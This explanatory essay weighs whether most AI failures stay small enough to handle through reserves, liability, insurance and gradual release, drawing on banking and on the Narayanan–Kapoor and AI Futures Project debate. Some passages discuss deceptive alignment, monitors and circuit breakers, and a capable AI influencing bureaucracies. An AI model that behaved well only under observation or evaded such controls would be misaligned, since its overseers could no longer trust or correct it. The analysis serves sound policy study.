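# The case that most AI failures stay bounded enough for reserves, liability and gradual deployment

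## How a loss-absorbing buffer works and what it assumes about failures

How strictly governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depends in part on how bad its failures can get. Some critics of strict regulation expect the damage to stay limited. If a chatbot gives bad advice or an automated agent deletes a company's records, somebody can add up the loss, pay for it and fix the cause. A failure is bounded if the people and institutions that survive it can pay for the damage and repair it. If nearly all AI failures are bounded, society can treat them roughly as it treats bad loans. It lets banks lend, knowing that some borrowers will default, and makes sure the banks can absorb the losses.

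The strongest skeptical case is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a new technology will go wrong, so safety comes mostly from using it, seeing what breaks and repairing it. On this view, a rule that blocks use until developers prove safety also blocks the experience that would make the technology safe, and delays the public benefits. And if AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt, as *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues, its errors should be small enough for society to handle.

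The opposing case requires only one exception, such as an AI failure that would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No fund could pay for such an unrecoverable catastrophe, and society could not return to its former course or try again. Anyone who takes the possibility seriously will want to prevent it, and will consider a long record of small, fully compensated accidents irrelevant.

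### One bank, two losses

A bank might have loans and other assets worth 100, funded by 92 borrowed from depositors and bondholders and 8 supplied by its owners. The owners' 8 is the bank's equity, or capital. If loans worth 5 go bad, assets fall to 95, the bank still owes 92, and the owners' stake shrinks to 3. The lenders lose nothing. If the loss is 12 instead, assets fall to 88 against debts of 92, so the owners lose everything and the lenders are short by 4.

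In the broad sense, a buffer is any money or spare capacity that absorbs a loss so that the failure does not spread. Bank capital is one such buffer. It is the part of a bank's funding that the bank does not have to repay and can therefore afford to lose. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against thinking of capital as a pile of cash, as the phrase "holding capital" suggests. A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash and fail if too many depositors want their money on the same day.

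A bank doesn't need capital for the losses it expects, because the borrowers who repay can cover them through the interest they pay. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them never to repay. Without interest it would expect to get back £95, but if it charges everyone slightly more than 5%, it expects to get back the full £100. The £5 lost to defaults is an expected loss, an ordinary cost of doing business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the amount outstanding at default, and the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. If the bank could recover half of every bad loan, its expected loss would drop from £5 to £2.50.

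Capital covers unexpected losses, the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average. The committee bases a bank's required capital on the rate of bank failure that supervisors are willing to accept. Its formula uses a confidence level of 99.9%, so if the model is right, losses will exceed the bank's resources in about one year in a thousand. In the worst case, a bank would lose its entire loan book in a year, but the committee rejects holding capital against that as "economically inefficient". The rules have changed a good deal since 2005, but the Bank for International Settlements' current Basel Framework still uses its capital formula for unexpected losses and handles expected losses separately. Even in banking, where the idea is most developed, supervisors deliberately set the buffer well below the worst-case loss.

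### Liability, insurance and gradual release

Reserves belong with three other tools in "buffer-style oversight", a term used here for rules that accept some failures and rely on payment and learning to contain them.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm compensate the victim. Under a negligence standard, the victim has to show that the other party was careless. Under strict liability, the other party pays even if it was careful. A company pays only after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care beforehand.

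Insurance spreads a loss over many people who each pay a premium. To set the premium, an insurer has to know roughly how often the loss occurs and how much it costs. James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, recalls a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Knight used "risk" only for contingencies that people can calculate, and therefore insure. He used "uncertainty" for those that nobody can calculate, about which entrepreneurs must still make decisions.

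Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps. A developer might start with a few hundred testers, or let an AI agent draft payments but not send them, and widen access once the early faults are fixed. The small steps act as the buffer, because a flaw does less damage when it reaches a few hundred people than when it reaches a billion.

All of these tools let the failure happen. Prevention-first oversight instead forbids or delays an activity until someone shows that it is safe enough, as drug regulators do when they require clinical trials before a sale. Its best-known form is the precautionary principle, a version of which San Francisco wrote into law in 2003. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the city may not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky quote the ordinance in an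 article for Econlib, an economics website, and object that it doesn't weigh the harm that regulation itself may do. Most industries are subject to both approaches. A bank, for example, needs a licence before it opens and capital afterwards. The dispute over AI is mainly about which approach should take priority when they conflict.

### Five conditions

The bank's buffer works only if the loss is small enough to pay for, doesn't hit everyone at once, and can be repaired. People also have to notice the failure in time to respond, and someone solvent must remain to pay and to correct the cause.

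The most obvious of these is size, since a buffer of 8 covers a loss of 5 but not one of 12. Choosing the size requires a decent estimate of how large losses get, and even bank supervisors do not fully trust theirs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from July 2026, defends keeping a leverage ratio, a cruder rule that compares capital with total exposures, arguing that risk weights contain errors. Banks have long records of defaults to work from, while whoever sizes a reserve for a new kind of AI accident will have far less data.

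The condition about everyone at once is less obvious and probably more important. A lender survives five defaults in a hundred because the other 95 borrowers keep paying, and that stops working when borrowers share a fate. The Basel formula gives a sense of how quickly. For a large book of small loans, the share that defaults in the one-in-a-thousand bad year is

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

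where PD is the average yearly default rate, N is the standard normal distribution function and G its inverse. R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the borrowers' fortunes move together. With R at zero, individual bad luck averages out, and a book with a PD of 5% sees 5% of its loans default even in the bad year. With R at 0.2 the figure is 38%. No single borrower has become any riskier on average. Losses of this sort are correlated losses, and AI has an obvious way of producing them: thousands of companies may run the same model, so one defect could hit them all in the same week.

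Repair is easy in banking because a bad loan costs money, which other money can replace exactly. Few other harms are as easy to repair. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) gives the example of polluted underground water supplies, which take centuries to regenerate even if the polluter compensates the people who drank from them.

Nobody can draw on a reserve or halt a release until someone notices the harm. A lender learns of a missed payment within weeks. By Morone and Woodhouse's account, evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to become persuasive, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Delay also weakens liability. Short finds that tort law has done a poor job of deterring corporations from causing latent injuries, which surface long after exposure.

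A buffer also assumes that the firm survives to pay for the damage and reform. After the loss of 12, the bank's owners have nothing left to pay with and no firm left to reform, so a deposit insurer or the state has to step in. Depositors who see one bank fail may also withdraw their money from others that hold similar loans. If an AI developer's buffer consists largely of its own market value, the accident that creates the claims may also wipe out the means of paying them. Even when the firm can pay, if nobody finds and removes the cause, the same failure will happen again with a smaller reserve to cover it.

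Morone and Woodhouse arrived at a similar list by asking why trial and error might fail for technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals. They named the huge scale of the trials, irreversible results, late feedback and the number of hazards to watch (more than sixty thousand chemicals were then in commercial use in the United States). They were surprised to find no catastrophe in the American record. This gives the skeptics some support, but trial and error wasn't the only safeguard. The process behind the record also included protection against the worst outcomes in advance, cautious assumptions and deliberate testing. Morone and Woodhouse also allowed that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the damage had yet to emerge.

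### Two meanings of "most"

"Most AI failures stay bounded" can mean that most incidents are small, or that small incidents account for most of the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 accidents a year at $1 million each, or $1 billion in all, and that every year there is also a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The disaster adds $100 million to the expected yearly harm, so the small accidents make up about 91% of the total. If the disaster would instead cost $1 trillion, it adds $10 billion, and the small accidents' share falls to about 9%. Losses like those in the second case are called heavy-tailed, because the rare largest events account for much of the total.

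In both versions, almost every incident is small. Their ten-year records would usually be identical, because each has about a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster for that long. An insurer that built a fund from those records and added a sensible margin would do well in the $10 billion world but fall far short in the other.

Relying on buffers alone makes sense only if most of the expected harm lies in small incidents and those incidents are repairable, visible and reasonably independent of one another. A long list of minor accidents shows that such accidents are common, but not that they account for most of the expected harm. Showing that also requires an argument about the size and probability of events that have not happened yet.

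### Anticipation, resilience and the dilemma of control

Political scientists had much the same argument about nuclear reactors in the 1970s. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* after the Three Mile Island accident, Aaron Wildavsky (1979) contrasted anticipation, which tries to stop harms before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He complained that people had begun to demand trials with a guarantee against error, a standard he thought the steam engine would never have met. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from. A society that spends its resources guarding against imagined dangers also has less left to deal with the ones it didn't foresee.

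Nine years later, Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight but requires a stock of general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organization. On Short's reading, Wildavsky preferred resilience except where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Short thought this went too far. Wildavsky had argued that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that some of the credit for greater safety belongs to public health monitoring, which is partly the work of governments acting in advance.

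Wildavsky conceded in the 1979 letter that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had argued that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The 1988 book reserves anticipation for dangers that people understand well, while the 1978 article calls for it wherever recovery is impossible, whether or not anyone understands the danger. A permanent AI catastrophe, if one is possible, would be both poorly understood and impossible to recover from, so the 1978 test would call for anticipation and the 1988 test would advise against it.

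David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this to groups that acquire an interest in keeping the technology. The problem counts against both prevention and learning from failure, because regulators who act early lack knowledge and those who wait for evidence lack control.

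Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment before it sets in. He also thought a system of many small units left more room for choice than one that depended on a few very large ones. This advice supports iterative deployment, but releasing AI in steps helps only as long as reversing a step remains practical for the developer and its customers.

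## Why skeptics expect AI harms to arrive gradually, and the objections

Gradual release works as a buffer only if people have time to react between one step and the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think society will supply much of that time whether or not anyone plans it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect capable models to take decades to change the economy. Since they think AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, they expect the harm to arrive slowly too.

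### From a model to a changed workplace

The argument separates four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. People and firms then adopt the product, and eventually organizations, habits and laws adapt to it. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with software: a language model, then an AI code editor, then individuals who build simple apps with it, and finally a world of extremely personalized software.

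Different obstacles slow each stage. Turning a model into a product takes time because a system that can do a task is often not reliable enough to sell. AlphaZero learned chess in only hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. Much of the knowledge in many organizations is also unwritten, so models can't read it, and the learning may have to be repeated in each industry or even each firm.

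Adoption has been slow even for technologies that plainly worked. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in early figures for generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

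Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for such caution is that complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

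The 2025 essay reasonably offers this as a reason why diffusion is slow. But the hospitals were using the tool before they knew about the flaw, so the trial and error that exposed it involved real patients.

### Earning trust and keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform well where little is at stake before organizations let it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it, so it would never be trusted with a decision that could endanger a city.

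Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that markets reward caution comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded conservatively and became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulators helped, mostly because they could revoke licenses. Social media is Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample. It is easy to tell which car hit someone, but researchers argue for years about whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers, so the company has less reason to change. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Liability and reserves should work much better for uses that resemble cars, because both depend on people noticing a harm and tracing it to its source.

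Trust also depends on how much control people keep. Narayanan and Kapoor favor engineering practices that lie between relying entirely on the model's training and having a person approve every action. People who must approve every action usually end up approving everything without looking. Auditors examine a system before release and periodically afterwards, while monitors watch it in use and alert a person when something looks wrong. A rule of "least privilege" gives the system only the access its task requires. Fail-safes return it to a harmless state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset limit. An AI agent that handles a hospital's purchasing, for instance, might halt if the day's orders exceed a set sum.

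All this calls for better measurements than a benchmark score. In a paper described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that gets nine tasks out of ten right may rank first on a benchmark, but a company would need to know when it fails, and how badly, before letting it run payroll.

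The staged account of trust is weakest in assuming that good behavior at low stakes predicts good behavior at high stakes. This is reasonable for an incompetent system, which will tend to fail at easy jobs too, but much less so for a system that behaves well because it is being observed, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. A long record of good conduct would then show only that the system could recognize a test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. In their view, developers can examine a model's internals, advances in AI also improve the detection of deception, and defenses outside the model remain if both fail.

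### Defenses outside the model

Much of the argument depends on defenses outside the model. To trick an employee into revealing a password, an attacker may use AI to scan social media, pick a target and write an email. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. If its developer makes it refuse all such requests, honest users lose a useful tool, but if it complies, criminals benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses must be "downstream", where the attack lands: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and trained staff. They expect the same defenses to help against an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions.

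Resilience, in their sense, includes reducing the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, leads to harm, as well as limiting the damage if it does. A reserve pays for a hospital's losses after a cyberattack, while resilience also means that the hospital has fixed its software beforehand and can still treat patients during the attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the idea in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, published in May 2026. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought that the dangers of AI might justify extraordinary government action. Their main example is computer security. On the early internet, self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to make systems harder to attack, without restricting access to computers.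 Companies paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Programmers also built automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

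Kapoor and Narayanan argue that physical obstacles limit the risk from biological weapons. Even if AI makes the necessary information easier to find, an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, governments can track access to hazardous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past these checks to find gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

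The security example is good evidence that a society can absorb a sudden gain in attacking power, but it applies only partly to biology. The fuzzer helped defenders find the same flaw an attacker would have found, and they could then fix it with an update. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, so the biological case depends much more on whether the physical obstacles hold.

Electricity grids and water systems raise a different problem, because their operators are adding AI to their own systems. *Load-Bearing*, a December paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications faster than operators can safeguard it. The paper notes that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s.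 An AI failure at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one at a utility may cause a blackout. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications to run, so failures could spread from AI to these services or from these services to AI.

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and his coauthors want federal and state government and private business to start now to apply the established practices for bringing digital technology into critical systems. They argue that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse course, and later repairs may become impractical or too expensive. This is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. They also describe AI as spreading at "breakneck speed", which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of slow diffusion in high-stakes work. Both sides recommend resilience, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slow enough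 to leave time to build it, while Pendleton and his coauthors see a race to build it before AI is widely adopted.

### What the skeptics concede

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training before it uses an AI system, but a criminal attacking the hospital needs only an account or a downloaded model. The argument from slow diffusion therefore covers jobs and most workplace accidents but not deliberate misuse. The harm from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

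Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that past adjustments were painful. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They do not expect the AI transition to go smoothly by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Governments have underinvested in fixing this because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is not known for managing well. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected part of the defense.

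Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only months. Kapoor and Narayanan use this as an argument against nonproliferation, because restrictions that delay access by a few months cannot replace better defenses. But the short lag also leaves little time to build those defenses. The institutional slowness that delays a hospital's adoption of AI also delays its security upgrades. Attackers benefit from the late upgrades, and the hospital's slow adoption of AI does not hinder them.

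### The AI Futures Project's reply

The best-known rebuttal is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which challenged the essay's account of diffusion, its claims about speed limits and its confidence that AI can be controlled. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly. It expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thought this would make most arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

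The group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own phones. The group cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. As an example of an aggressive company, it pointed to the owner of a major social media site, whose chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" after an update days earlier. The company briefly took the chatbot down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

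Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that such figures lump trivial uses with serious ones. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 76%, presumably because the surveys defined clinical use differently. A second opinion is also a fairly safe use, because the doctor still decides. The skeptics have the stronger argument about doctors, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede a point that weakens the larger case. With earlier technologies, slow deployment gave people time to learn before they had to choose, and they write that AI has removed this buffer. New capabilities and their defects now reach everyone at once, even if most organizations take years to reorganize.

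The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know the technology better than anyone, face little regulation and can start using a new model the day it is ready. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it offers little argument to rebut on that point.

The group saw no reason why real-world speed limits should hold AI to a pace of decades. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars needed twenty years because their software learned so little from each hour on the road, and future systems may learn more from less. The group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation of AI research would increase gradually, without a single moment of takeoff, but was not reassured, because a gradual increase can still be too fast for anyone to respond.

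The deepest disagreement is about control. The AI Futures Project accepted that audits, permissions and monitoring are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they give people more time, but said they would not be enough against far more capable AI. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that the defender's own tools can be trusted. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state can assume neither, so it also tries to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. By this analogy, people have to get the AI's goals right (alignment) as well as restrict what it can do. The group added that there would be no defense if the AI systems guarding a network and those attacking it were both misaligned, though it allowed that a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems might be manageable. The defenses themselves could suffer correlated losses,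 as in the bank example.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without aligning it is not particularly hard. Much of their confidence comes from a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, human auditors can keep up. If they are wrong, auditors will have to supervise systems whose plans they can't follow, with help from other AI systems that they can't fully check either. The success of today's control tools can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect those tools to work on current systems.

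Skeptics think even self-improving AI would face external obstacles, such as laws, scarce data and the need for real-world experiments, which a better technical design wouldn't remove. The AI Futures Project answered that a sufficiently capable system could help overcome these too, for instance by influencing the bureaucracies that impose them. Narayanan and Kapoor's position has since become more conditional. In their 2025 guide, they applied the framework even to self-improving AI, but acknowledged in a footnote that such AI would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

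### Fast models and slow organizations in 2026

The figures both sides used in 2025 are already dated, and some of the best newer evidence for slow diffusion comes from software, the industry that adopted AI most eagerly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not keep pace, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

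A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 are coding and the rest go to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the total falls to 77, so the same team can ship about 30% more. If the coding took no time at all, the total would still be 64 hours, and the team could ship only 56% more. These proportions are invented, and the researchers measured activity rather than hours, but the calculation illustrates the skeptics' argument that once AI has sped up one stage, the other stages limit the overall pace.

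The finding is about useful output, though, and harm doesn't always have to pass through the same stages. A hacker who wants to break into one company's network needs working code but no product manager, marketing or customers. And if AI learns to review, test and plan as well as it writes code, the other 64 hours will start to shrink too.

Evidence of rapid progress comes from pretraining, the early stage of development in which a language model learns to predict text. "Pretraining loss" measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to 2022, using passages from its own code that the models had not trained on. It reported the loss as the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration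 in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

That result is striking, but it describes one company's models over less than a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and made two years of delayed progress at once. If so, the steep line would partly reflect a company catching up, and might not last.

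Loss also doesn't directly measure what a model can do for a user, let alone what users do with it. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. The Swedish technology site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. But the evidence for acceleration doesn't rest on loss alone. Months before OpenAI released its figures, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which it attributed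 to models that reason before answering.

The biggest change came on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

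The test measures how well a system handles novelty, an ability that skeptics might reasonably have expected to take years. A failed game harms nobody, so the test doesn't measure performance where errors do harm, and in that respect it is closer to AlphaZero's chess than to driving. With a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The software around a model can therefore change its score by thirty points, which supports the distinction between a model and a product but also suggests that turning a model into a product need not take long.

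None of this contradicts the findings on software releases. Loss and ARC-AGI-3 scores measure the capabilities of the best models that companies can build, while releases and downloads measure the output of organizations that use AI. Capabilities can improve sharply while that output hardly changes. Skeptics such as Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still regard human and organizational change as the bottleneck. The adoption figures are the better guide to accidents that can happen only if a hospital or bank hands over important decisions to AI, while the capability figures are the better guide to attacks that use a downloaded model.

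AI companies are the hardest case for the skeptics, because the people who build the models there also adopt them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from a METR assessment in November that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He took this as strong evidence that full automation of the research was closer, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate on its own. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended research, where it has not. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve. A run of accepted papers would be strong evidence against their view, since a company that can automate its own research doesn't have to wait for others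 to adopt its product.

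## How large AI losses have been and how much rare events matter

Slow adoption would give people time to build reserves against AI failures, but they would still have to decide how large those reserves should be. Past losses are the natural starting point, and so far most have been small and a few very large.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the latest 148 additions, and most of the losses stated in dollars are small. A woman in Ontario reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. Someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading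 bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. Delivery robots crashed into bus shelters, and courts sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. But the list also includes several deaths, including those in an American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

These counts are a poor guide to how often AI does harm. For example, Atherton noticed fake videos about an election in Kosovo and worked backward through the local news, which added a cluster of Kosovo entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a change in the raw count may reflect a change in how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, or how often that use goes wrong. Entries also differ in how many instances they cover. In a case study, the researchers searched the database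 for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances, because some described a single person and others summarized a pattern across many users.

The databases also miss a lot. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three of them into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2%. For 1,901 incidents, they could check what the company had told investors before and after. In half of these cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Company filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to social systems. For example, when changes to Google's search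 algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention this type of risk in its filings. American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, but this loss fell on the news sites.

Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper can report. But some totals include events that harmed nobody. The monitor run by the OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, including an experiment in which AI agents developed their own shorthand.

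The rate of harm gives skeptics some support. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of leading AI systems grew by about 350% a year. If so, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but a decline is what one would expect if developers and users were learning from mistakes.

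The same report finds signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements from an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. AI can become safer per use and still cause larger individual losses, because people trust it with more important work.

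### Lawsuits and the largest payments

Lawsuits put dollar figures on harm. Cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years, according to data cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper. The 978% figure is less precise than it sounds, because Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) gives the same percentage for a period starting in 2012. Growth of 978% also makes the total only almost eleven times as large, which is easy when the total starts near zero.

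The number of AI lawsuits is even less certain. Trout and colleagues put American consumer suits at about 800 in 2025 alone. A monitor run by the consulting firm J.S. Held contained only 468 AI disputes in total, 115 of them filed in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). The two counts are presumably based on different definitions of an AI lawsuit. Both count claims, many of which courts have yet to decide.

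The largest payment so far settled a copyright lawsuit, not a claim over a malfunction. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over material it had gathered to train its models. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement left the underlying legal question open, so it set no precedent for the cases pending against other developers. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, though EconoFact considers it unclear exactly how much of the money comes directly from the company.

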